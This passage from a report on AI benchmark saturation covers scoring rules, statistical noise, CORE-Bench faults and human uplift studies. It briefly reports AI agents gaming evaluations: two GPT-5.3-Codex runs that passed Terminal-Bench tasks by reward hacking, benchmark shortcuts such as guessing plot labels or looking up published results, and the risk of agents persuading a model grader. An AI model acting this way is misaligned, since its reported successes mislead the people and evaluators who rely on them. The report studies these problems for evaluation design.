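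Stored knowledge may also explain much of ScienceFlow's lead over a simpler scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, ScienceFlow scored 70.2%, while DeepSeek's own scaffold scored only 33.3% with a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues disabled the task-specific knowledge that such scaffolds start with and repeated the comparison on 16 competitions. ScienceFlow still had four times as long, but it led by only 8.3 points (25.0% to 16.7%).

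With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ScienceFlow fell behind DeepSeek's own scaffold, scoring 68.8% on the same 16 competitions compared with 77.1%. MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 scored lower than ScienceFlow. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised scaffolds can become a hindrance as models improve, because they make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

However, the 16 competitions probably exaggerate the effect of the better model. In DeepSeek's own scaffold, the two models differ by 60 points on this subset and by 28 points on all 75 competitions. The reversal is still good evidence that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model it uses, so one cannot simply add a gain measured with one model to the gain from switching to another.

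HMA's own record also has more than one cause. Opus 5 scored 72.4% when it worked alone in a single session. It scored 76.0% when it worked in short sessions, starting each with an empty context and keeping only its files. Alternating with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average to 78.2%. Fresh starts may therefore account for more than half of the 5.8-point gain, but the 76.0% score comes from a single run of each competition, which is too little to determine the exact split.

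More time usually helps, but the size of the gain varies. PiEvolve, another agent on the official leaderboard, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24 hours with the same models. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48 hours, but beat the median team in the same number of competitions. It had one run at each time limit, so some of the difference in medals could be luck. ScienceFlow's developers report that at least one of their three runs had won a medal in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end.

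Longer runs don't mainly explain the most recent records. Opus 5 on its own reached 72.4% in six hours on one A10, more than any earlier system in the table reached in 12 or 24 hours, except Disarray, which had leaked answers.

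## What information is lost once models pass the experts, and can better scoring recover it?

Suppose a task asks for a faster program. The starting code takes 20 minutes, and an expert's version, the reference, takes 10. Four agents submit programs that take 18, 12, 8 and 1 minutes. The scoring rule determines how much a reader learns about them:

| Running time (minutes) | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Base-2 log ratio |
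|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.32 |

Pass-or-fail grading doesn't record how far a result is from the passing mark, so a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt, and a narrow win the same as a huge one. Partial credit can separate two programs that are slower than the reference, but it is capped at the reference's performance, so two faster programs still tie. As models improve, more of their runs beat the reference and get the same score.

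The last column is log₂(10 / running time), the number of times a program halves the reference's running time. Going from 8 minutes to 1 takes three halvings, so the two winners' scores differ by three points.

Random error is a separate problem. Even a scale with plenty of room above the top models' scores can't rank two models if another run or another set of tasks would change their scores by more than the gap between them.

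### When chance is larger than the gap

On 75 independent tasks, the number in MLE-bench, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 75) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. (The saturation index deliberately uses a larger value.) At 94%, the standard error is 2.7 points. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 4.4 points, which is more than the difference itself. A four-point gap would only just become statistically significant with about 350 tasks, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 720.

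Even this formula understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals that should have contained the true pass rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also wrongly gives a standard error of zero for a model that passes all 75 tasks. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, would put that model's true pass rate between 95% and 100%.

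Comparing two models task by task usually gives a more precise result, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4%. Averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 1% and 2%.

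With one attempt per task, a paired test alone would not distinguish scores of 90% and 94%. The test uses only tasks that one model passes and the other fails. Even if the better model passes all of these, it needs at least six for significance at the 5% level, since two equal models would split five such tasks 5–0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. Six of 75 tasks is a gap of eight percentage points, and these scores differ by only four.

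Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from the agents' own inconsistency. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and scaffold ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words did not eliminate the variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of less than about 2.4 points between two agents could easily be chance, even with three runs per agent.

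More runs do not remove score differences caused by the test setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and least computing resources. The same caution applies to the best MLE-bench systems, which ran on different hardware.

The gaps between the top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are too small for any practical number of similar tasks to show which entry is better. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the 30 highest-scoring entries and found no significant difference in any of the 29 adjacent pairs. The ten best entries all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that distinguish them. In the paper's example pair, 54 problems were solved by only one of the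 two agents, and one agent solved two more than the other. If that pattern continued, it would take about 26,000 problems to establish which is better. About 900 would be enough if the 54 problems had split roughly 32 to 22.

The tests also accept some incorrect solutions. SWE-ABS used stricter tests to re-check solutions that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) analysed the results. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but so did removing the same share of passes at random, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

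A new scoring rule does not correct faulty tests, but it can reduce the effect of chance somewhat, because a measured running time carries more information than a pass.

### The same runs under different scoring rules

To see how much a scoring rule matters, Dong and colleagues took runs that other teams had released and scored them again. Three of their eight benchmarks provide only passes and failures: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of desktop software. The other five also record a quantity for each run:

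- **ALE-Bench** consists of 40 programming contests with open-ended optimisation problems. The reference is the median human contestant.
- **SWE-fficiency** asks agents to speed up real software, with an expert's speed-up as the reference.
- **AlgoTune** asks for faster numerical programs. To pass, a program must run 1.1 times as fast as the reference solver.
- **METR's time-horizon tasks** use the performance of human participants.
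- **MLE-bench** gives a pass for any medal. For graded scoring, the reference is the gold cut-off.

Dong and colleagues sorted the ten best models (SWE-fficiency had only seven) into tiers under each scoring rule. A tier is a group of models that a statistical test can't separate, so more tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference (%) | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass or fail | Tiers, credit capped at the reference | Tiers, credit above the reference |
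|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not available |
| MLE-bench | 10.8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ALE-Bench shows the loss most clearly. Its official contest score separates the top ten models into three tiers. If runs are scored only on whether they beat the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fall into one tier. Giving partial credit up to the median doesn't separate them, but giving credit above it restores all three tiers. The tasks and the agents' work are the same under every scoring rule, so the rule alone makes the benchmark look saturated.

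The benefit is much smaller elsewhere. AlgoTune gains one tier, although most of its runs beat the reference. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference helps most. The official score does worst there because its harmonic mean lets a few failed tasks dominate the result. A graded score can therefore still hide differences if it is averaged poorly.

On MLE-bench, graded scoring made the ranking worse. Dong and colleagues found that the paired version of the saturation index rose from 0.10 with medal scoring to 0.73 when models also got credit for how far they scored above the gold cut-off. They attribute this to extreme values in Kaggle's measures. A likely reason for these values is that the median and gold scores are almost equal in some competitions, so a tiny improvement counts as a very large multiple of the gap between them.

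However, this result comes from agents much weaker than today's best. Only 10.8% of their runs beat the gold cut-off, while HMA earned gold in 53.8% of its attempts. Credit above gold may be more useful for systems like HMA, which reach that range much more often, but nobody has published that comparison.

### What Terminal-Bench measures and throws away

One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query, checks whether the time is below a threshold, and discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues found a measured quantity like this in 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

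They re-ran 13 of these tasks with the tests changed only to print the quantity. Four models each attempted every task three times, and the 156 runs cost about $115 at list prices. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate, and GPT-5.3-Codex was behind them.

The three tied models differed greatly on some tasks. All their runs passed a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Opus 5's typical solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the baseline. The other two models' typical solutions ran only 1.3 times as fast as the baseline, about the same as the reference solution. On a task about reconstructing a model, the three models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all four models, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution.

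The evidence for a new overall ranking is weaker. The printed quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass rates did. The additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini, could not be separated when only passing runs were compared. Three attempts per task are enough to reveal a tenfold difference on one task but not to rank models reliably across 13 tasks.

Printing the quantity also exposed two runs in which GPT-5.3-Codex had passed by reward hacking, because their values were conspicuously different. A benchmark that records only passes would have counted both runs as ordinary successes.

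### Would a harder pass mark do?

A benchmark's maintainers could respond to saturation by raising the pass mark. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, where any contest score can serve as the mark. They divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and counted the tiers in each group's top ten:

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models |
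|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 |
| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 |
| Linear score | 1 | 1 |
| Log ratio, limited to 3 | 2 | 3 |

Requiring agents to beat the contest winner separates the later models a little, but 89% of the earlier ones then score zero on everything. A single threshold distinguishes only models near its own level, so raising it shifts the useful range without widening it. Using several thresholds per contest covers a wider range, and a continuous score works like a very large number of thresholds.

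Many of the later models' release dates are estimates, but when Dong and colleagues used only the 32 later models with verifiable dates, the log ratio still gave three tiers and the median-human mark still gave one. They tested only one benchmark with fixed tasks, so the result does not show that a new version with harder tasks would fail in the same way.

Maintainers can also remove tasks that every model solves. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks that all the newest models had solved in five out of five attempts. This saves money but does not improve the ranking. Liu and colleagues rescored the SWE-bench top thirty on only the 209 problems that distinguished the top twenty. The spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbours in the ranking still did not differ significantly, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result.

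### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose the following score for one task, which they then average over all tasks:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the submission passes a validity check and 0 otherwise. J is the measured quantity, such as running time, and J_base and J_ref are its values for the baseline and the reference. The baseline and anything worse score 0, the reference scores 1, and the maximum score is 3.

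With the 20-minute baseline and 10-minute reference from the start of this section, each halving of the running time adds one point. The 12-minute program scores 0.74 and the 8-minute program scores 1.32. The 1-minute program would score 4.32, but the limit reduces this to 3.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. Changing the unit, for instance from minutes to seconds, must not change the score, so only the ratio x = J / J_base can matter. Successive improvements should also add up. Making a program twice as fast and then three times as fast again should earn the same credit as making it six times as fast at once, or in symbols

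f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of log x. The first requirement is hard to dispute, but the second is a choice about what deserves credit. It gives a cut from 20 minutes to 10 the same credit as a cut from 2 minutes to 1, although the larger cut saves a user 10 times as many minutes.

Without the logarithm, a few extreme results can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the credit under a linear score, compared with 11% under the log ratio. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. For example, if the reference takes 10 minutes on each of two tasks, model A might finish both in 2.5 minutes, while model B finishes one in 1 minute and the other in 10. B has the higher average speed-up, at 5.5 against 4, but A has the higher average log ratio, at 2 against 1.66.

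The limit of 3 keeps weak references from inflating scores. If the baseline in the running example took 11 minutes instead of 20, the 8-minute program would score 3.34 without the limit, although it is only slightly faster than the expert's. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program 1.001 times as fast, and without a limit it would have contributed a third of the total score. Dong and colleagues also want designers to exclude tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline.

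But the limit is a new ceiling. In the original example, a 2.5-minute program already scores 3, the same as the 1-minute program. Only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench reach this ceiling. When runs reach it often, Dong and colleagues recommend a stronger reference, which four of the 13 Terminal-Bench tasks in their re-run needed.

Kaggle measures, which often have no natural zero, are scored with a linear version that has the same lower and upper limits. This version blurred the MLE-bench ranking.

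#### Dated anchors

Designers fix the baseline and the reference that anchor the score and record the date, so that a score of 1 means the same thing in later versions of the benchmark. When a task is scored on running time, they keep the two programs and rerun them on the machine used to test the agents, rather than reuse the old measurements. If a new chip halves every running time, the ratios stay the same.

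Anchors also reduce the work of linking an old version of a benchmark to a harder one. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half and ran three reference agents on both. Linking the two scales this way was one to three points less accurate than re-running every old model.

#### Cost as a separate axis

Models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in cost. The top ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were statistically tied, and Dong and colleagues had usage data for six of them. The median amount of text these six processed or wrote per run varied by a factor of 7.3. For the four with list prices, a run cost between $0.44 and $2.47, and the model with the highest price per unit of text was the cheapest per run.

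Cost is reported next to quality instead of being combined with it. On ALE-Bench, a score combining the two ranked the later models almost entirely by cost, and its correlation with the human contest rating was −0.35. Raising the weight on cost from 0.5 to 2 also reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

### Where graded scoring can't help

Many tasks have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, a test of agents that talk to users, although each sample had only 20 to 30 tasks. A repaired program either works or it doesn't, unless someone changes the task to also ask for speed. PaperBench already gives partial credit, but its scale ends at the published result, and no formula can extend it beyond that.

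Other tasks have a best possible result. On RE-Bench's scrambled-table task, for example, even a much more capable agent can't improve on a perfect repair. A graded score is more informative on the kernel task, where better results are still possible.

The log ratio can even be misleading close to an optimum. Suppose two programs each label 1,000 photographs, and one makes two mistakes while the other makes one. If J is the number of mistakes, the second program's J is half the first's, which counts as the same gain as cutting a running time from 10 minutes to 5. But the difference is a single photograph, which could easily be luck.

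Giving credit for performance above the reference also makes cheating more rewarding. On a benchmark with 13 tasks, one undetected hack can add 3/13, or 0.23, to the average under the clipped score, compared with at most 1/13, or 0.08, under pass-or-fail scoring. Dong and colleagues therefore require a strict validity check. They also don't let a language model score the work, since an agent might persuade it, though they present this as a design choice and not a research finding.

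RE-Bench would be the easiest of the three main benchmarks to improve, because its original score already gives credit for results above the reference. Publishing that score for each task, instead of only a pass rate, would show how much room is left and would require no new tasks or human participants.

### An order is not a distance

Better scoring can show more reliably that one model is ahead of another, but Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores still don't measure how much more capable the leading model is.

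He distinguishes two steps, one from the score to the skill that the test measures, and another from that skill to what people care about. Both relationships can be approximate if the goal is only to rank people. Someone who solves six of ten maths problems is probably better at maths than someone who solves four. Saying that the first person is 50% better would require ability to rise in exact proportion to the score, and a test with harder questions would produce a different ratio.

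Running is one of the exceptions because a stopwatch measures speed almost directly. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballing ability has no comparable unit, and Lewis sees AI ability as more like football than sprinting.

The problem also affects claims such as "twice expert level". On RE-Bench, the experts averaged 0.64, so an agent with 1.28 would have twice their score. Take a task where the starting code needs 100 minutes and the reference solution 50. A score of 0.64 then means a running time of 68 minutes, and 1.28 means 36 minutes. How many times better the agent looks depends on the scale:

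| Scale | Expert | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench formula | 0.64 | 1.28 | 2.0 |
| Same formula, if the starting code took 150 minutes | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.4 |
| Log ratio | 0.56 | 1.47 | 2.6 |
| Runs completed per hour | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.9 |

The agent is ahead on every scale, but it is "twice expert level" only on the first. If the starting code had been slower, the agent's lead would have looked much smaller, even with the same two final programs. The agent's program does run 1.9 times as fast as the expert's, but none of the four ratios measures how much better the agent is at engineering.

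Doubling the PhDs' PaperBench score of 41.4% would mean reaching 82.8%. The PhDs earned most of the available credit for code but very little for matching results, so the second 41 points would require different and probably harder work than the first.

Lewis makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, this one version update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined, which Lewis considers implausible.

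Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without an exact unit. One reader replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him. Another suggested asking about specific outcomes instead, such as how likely a model is to complete a problem that takes a skilled person a week. Lewis also prefers such questions to claims about general ability.

Averaging over several tasks can make even the order of the models unreliable. Models A and B above swap places depending on whether the average uses speed-ups or their logarithms. Dong and colleagues saw the same problem with percentile scores, where adding or removing other models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable scoring rules, and a claim about the size of a gap is easier to defend if it names the task and the quantity,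 such as "this agent's kernel runs 1.9 times as fast as the best expert's".

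## What can a saturated benchmark still be used for?

CORE-Bench asks agents questions about a paper's results, and the best agents now get almost all of them right. A graded score would not help, because each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers still use the benchmark to measure what a correct answer costs, how reliably an agent succeeds and which scaffold suits which model. They have also run a related experiment on how much time an agent saves people.

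### Running the authors' own code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results using the paper's own code and data, while PaperBench tests reproduction from scratch. CORE-Bench uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code in a form that others can run. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code finished in under 45 minutes, gave nearly the same results every time and also worked on their own machines. Half of the papers form the test set.

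To pass a task, the agent must correctly answer every question about the code's output, such as a model's test accuracy or the label on a plot's axis. The team ran each paper's code three times and accepts any number inside the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall 95% of the time.

The benchmark has three levels:

- **Easy:** the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
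- **Medium:** the agent receives a file that sets up the right software, and has to run the code.
- **Hard:** the agent receives only the code, the data and the authors' instructions. It has to install the software and work out which command produces the result.

CORE-Bench has no timed human baseline. Its reference is the team's own successful run of each paper's code, so the ceiling should be 100%.

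### From 21% to 95% in 15 months

In September 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues adapted for the benchmark. It passed 60.0% of the Easy tasks, 57.8% of the Medium ones and 21.5% of the Hard ones. On the Hard tasks, agents often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same software.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on the Hard tasks when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks.

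The two scores come from different grading methods. The automatic grader gave Opus 4.5 only 77.8%. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the new scaffold, noticed that the grader was rejecting valid answers. The team then checked the answers by hand, corrected the grades on eight tasks and dropped a ninth because its data was no longer online. Nobody regraded GPT-4o this way, but its score probably would have risen little, since it rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

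The scaffold affected scores even more than the grading did. Opus 4.5 had scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, and switching to Claude Code added 36 points before any grading corrections. The older Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent (51.1%) than in Claude Code (42.2%). Testing every model only in CORE-Agent would have suggested that CORE-Bench was only half solved.

### Faults that only strong agents exposed

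In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked strong agents' logs to see whether the remaining failures were real and the successes deserved. A language model flagged suspicious steps, and people then read the flagged runs and all the failed ones. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one fault.

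Seven of the errors were in the grading. Four tasks were impossible, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer on file. In another case, three test runs had all given the same result, but several agents failed the task without any visible mistake. The team ran the code twice more and got a different result.

A shortcut lets an agent answer without reproducing anything. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Another asked for a number the agent could get by counting rows in a data file.

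Most of these faults went unnoticed because weak agents were still struggling to install the software. The errors made strong agents look worse than they were, and the shortcuts could have made them look better, so no one could tell from the original score alone whether it was too high or too low.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Scores stayed near the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all 39, and five other combinations of model and settings each missed only one. If the best agents had depended on the shortcuts, their scores should have dropped. One possible shortcut remains, because the agents can search the web. In one run, GPT-5.4 could not find its input data and looked up the paper's published results instead, but it picked a number from the wrong experiment and failed.

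### Do the scores hold up in other fields?

Developers may have tuned their agents to the benchmark's three fields, so Nadgir and colleagues also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"). Its 19 tasks come from engineering (ten), physics (five), economics (two) and computer science (two). The researchers tested 12 versions of OpenAI's Codex scaffold with different models and settings. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100%, and the top five were too close to separate statistically.

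With so few tasks, each one is worth more than five points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 83%. The cleaning may also have raised the scores a little, because in the last round the team looked for faults only in tasks that agents had failed, and removed five of those tasks.

The new tasks cover a different field in the same format, so they do not address a more basic objection. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing on CodeOcean, whose projects are already easier to reproduce than most. Siegel and colleagues chose CodeOcean because checking a hundred ordinary papers would have taken too long. A score near 100% therefore means that agents can run well-prepared research code, but they may do worse on code that researchers never prepared for others to run.

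### What a correct answer costs

Cost differences were already large before CORE-Bench saturated. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent cost $412 and passed 23 tasks, or about $17.90 per task passed. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost $87 and passed 35 under automatic grading, or about $2.50 per task passed. These figures don't include the discounts that providers give when an agent resends the same text.

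On v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Someone who wants to check thousands of papers would find that cost difference more useful than knowing which of the two might pass one more task. Each combination had only one run, so the exact saving is uncertain.

Nadgir and colleagues also counted the text that the models read and wrote, and the results differed from those for dollar costs. Providers charge different prices, and some scaffolds make much better use of discounts than others. A price cut can make an agent look more efficient with no change to the model, so it helps to report both the amount of text and the dollar cost.

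### Consistency and confidence

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose both pass 36 of 39 tasks on average. Agent A always fails the same three, while agent B has a 7.7% chance of failing any task on any attempt. If a user runs each task three times and takes the majority answer, B's accuracy rises to at least 98.3% and A's stays at 92.3%. But a user who runs each task only once can learn which kinds of task not to give A, and can't do the same with B because its failures are random.

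To measure this, Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex five more times each. The more accurate models were also more consistent in their results and in how much text they used, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

After each run, the agent was asked how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell when commands had failed along the way, but failed commands did not predict wrong answers. No agent's stated confidence separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance, so a user could not rely on it to decide which answers to check. But at a 93% pass rate, an agent has only about 14 failures in 195 runs, so a weak ability to spot them would be hard to detect.

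The benchmark also revealed a problem in a scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex than with the later version 0.130, in which the agent issued a third fewer commands. Developers can use a saturated benchmark for routine checks like this because a sudden drop from near 100% is easy to see.

### Model or scaffold?

Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. The table shows the percentage of v1.1 tasks passed:

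| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes, and 14 of their 30 failures were timeouts. The models' reasoning settings also differed.

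Equal scores can come from failures on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the OpenCode and CORE-Agent scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved with at least one scaffold. Picking the right scaffold for each task could therefore have given either model 100%, though nobody knows which one to pick before the run.

Judging from the logs, the differences may come partly from how agents handled broken code. When the original code broke, agents that found and fixed the cause passed 95% of the time, while agents that gave up on it and wrote their own version passed 68%. The gap was nearly the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so harder tasks don't fully explain it. Codex runs used direct repairs 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent runs.

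### How much faster do people work with an agent?

Nadgir and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment on 20 papers from outside CORE-Bench. Ten were award-winning machine learning papers, and ten were social science papers that the Institute for Replication had already examined. Each task was to reproduce one specific number or finding by running the paper's code.

Five of the study's authors, all with a master's degree in data science, each attempted ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex and five without any generative AI. The 50 sessions lasted up to three hours each. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without, and nobody worked on a paper they had helped to select.

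Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the team estimated the agent's effect with a model that allows for both:

log(session length) = constant + β × (1 if working without the agent) + paper effect + person effect

The estimate for β was 0.7485, which means people took 2.11 times as long without the agent (e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11). The published standard error of 0.092 implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true speed-up on these papers may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did.

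Those five sessions also offer a rough human comparison for the near-perfect scores on the benchmark. Trained people working without AI got no result within three hours in a fifth of their attempts, though they worked on different papers from those in CORE-Bench.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did everything once a person had started it. In the other six, people had to help, for example by clarifying the task or redirecting the agent after a major error. The factor of 2.11 therefore mostly compares how long a person takes with how long an agent takes. It may greatly understate the working time saved, since a person can do something else while the agent runs.

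The sample was small, and the participants knew when they were using AI and may have hoped for a certain result. The award-winning papers may have had better code than usual. For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published result, but the study did not test whether people made more or fewer mistakes with the agent. People who reproduce a paper by hand may also understand it better, which session length does not measure.

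### METR's fixed-task pilot

Experiments that compare people with and without AI are becoming hard to run. METR started one with software developers in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who declined, which would make the measured benefit too small. Lower pay had also changed who took part, and working time was hard to measure for developers who ran several agents at once.

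METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, which is also the goal of one RE-Bench task. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

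Opus 4.6's pass rate on RE-Bench is so high that a better model could score almost no higher. The pilot had more room to show improvement because the script can keep getting faster and because METR measured how long people needed to reach a given result.

When progress slows late in a task, small differences in quality turn into large differences in time, so a speed-up of 1.8 does not measure how much better the final scripts were. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had cut the running time to 20 minutes after four hours and to 19 minutes after eight. A model that got people to 19 minutes in four hours would count as twice as fast, although the running time at that point would be only one minute shorter.

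METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research. The pilot used only one task, so its result may not carry over to other kinds of research.

Repeating the exercise for each new model could be fairly cheap. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people with the latest AI on 50 fixed tasks of about an hour each. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

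### Why time and cost can still separate models

An agent that already passes every task can still become faster and cheaper. Time and cost can also be compared on every task, even when all the agents pass. Suppose two agents both pass all 39 tasks, and one is cheaper on 33 of them. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one, but if they were equally expensive, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

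Cost comparisons are also fairer when all the agents have high accuracy. An agent that gives up immediately costs very little to run, so comparing costs is not very informative when one agent passes half the tasks and another passes nearly all of them.

However, a session can't be shorter than the time the code takes to run. If a person needs two hours to reproduce a paper and the code runs for 40 minutes of that, an agent that did everything else instantly would make the session only three times as fast. As agents improve, session times will cluster near the code's running time. METR's measure of active human time is less affected, because people can leave the code running unattended.

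### What a speed-up can't show about autonomous research

A speed-up on one kind of task has a limited effect on research as a whole. If reproducing results takes a tenth of a researcher's time, doing it 2.11 times as fast raises the researcher's overall pace by only about 6%:

1 / (0.9 + 0.1 / 2.11) ≈ 1.06

People also change what they work on once a task takes little time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work, and finds that the three can differ substantially. An experiment with a fixed task doesn't measure how people choose what to work on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much faster a whole company works.

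Speed-up results are also weak evidence of what an agent could do alone. In METR's pilot, people could reject a bad idea or notice a faulty measurement, and the final result does not show how often they did. A model could score well by being a quick assistant to someone who makes the important decisions. The 19 sessions in which the agent worked alone are better evidence of autonomy, but a person had already chosen the paper and the exact result to reproduce. The agent also had the paper's original code and a published result to check its answer against, and a new research question comes with neither.

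## What do newer tests use as a yardstick above expert level?

Several tests from 2026 withhold the answer or use problems with no known answer, so an agent can't check its work against one the way it could when reproducing a published finding. These tests measure the agent against a yardstick at or above expert level, which may be the best published result, the best possible score, a human discovery the model has never seen, or the judgment of experts in the field.

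The same result looks better or worse depending on the yardstick. Suppose a program solves 60% of a set of problems, and an agent improves it to 76%. A new human method reaches 80%, the best published result is 90%, and a perfect program would solve everything:

| Yardstick | Level | Share of the gap the agent closed |
|---|---|---|
| New human method | 80% | 80% |
| Best published result | 90% | 53% |
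| Best possible score | 100% | 40% |

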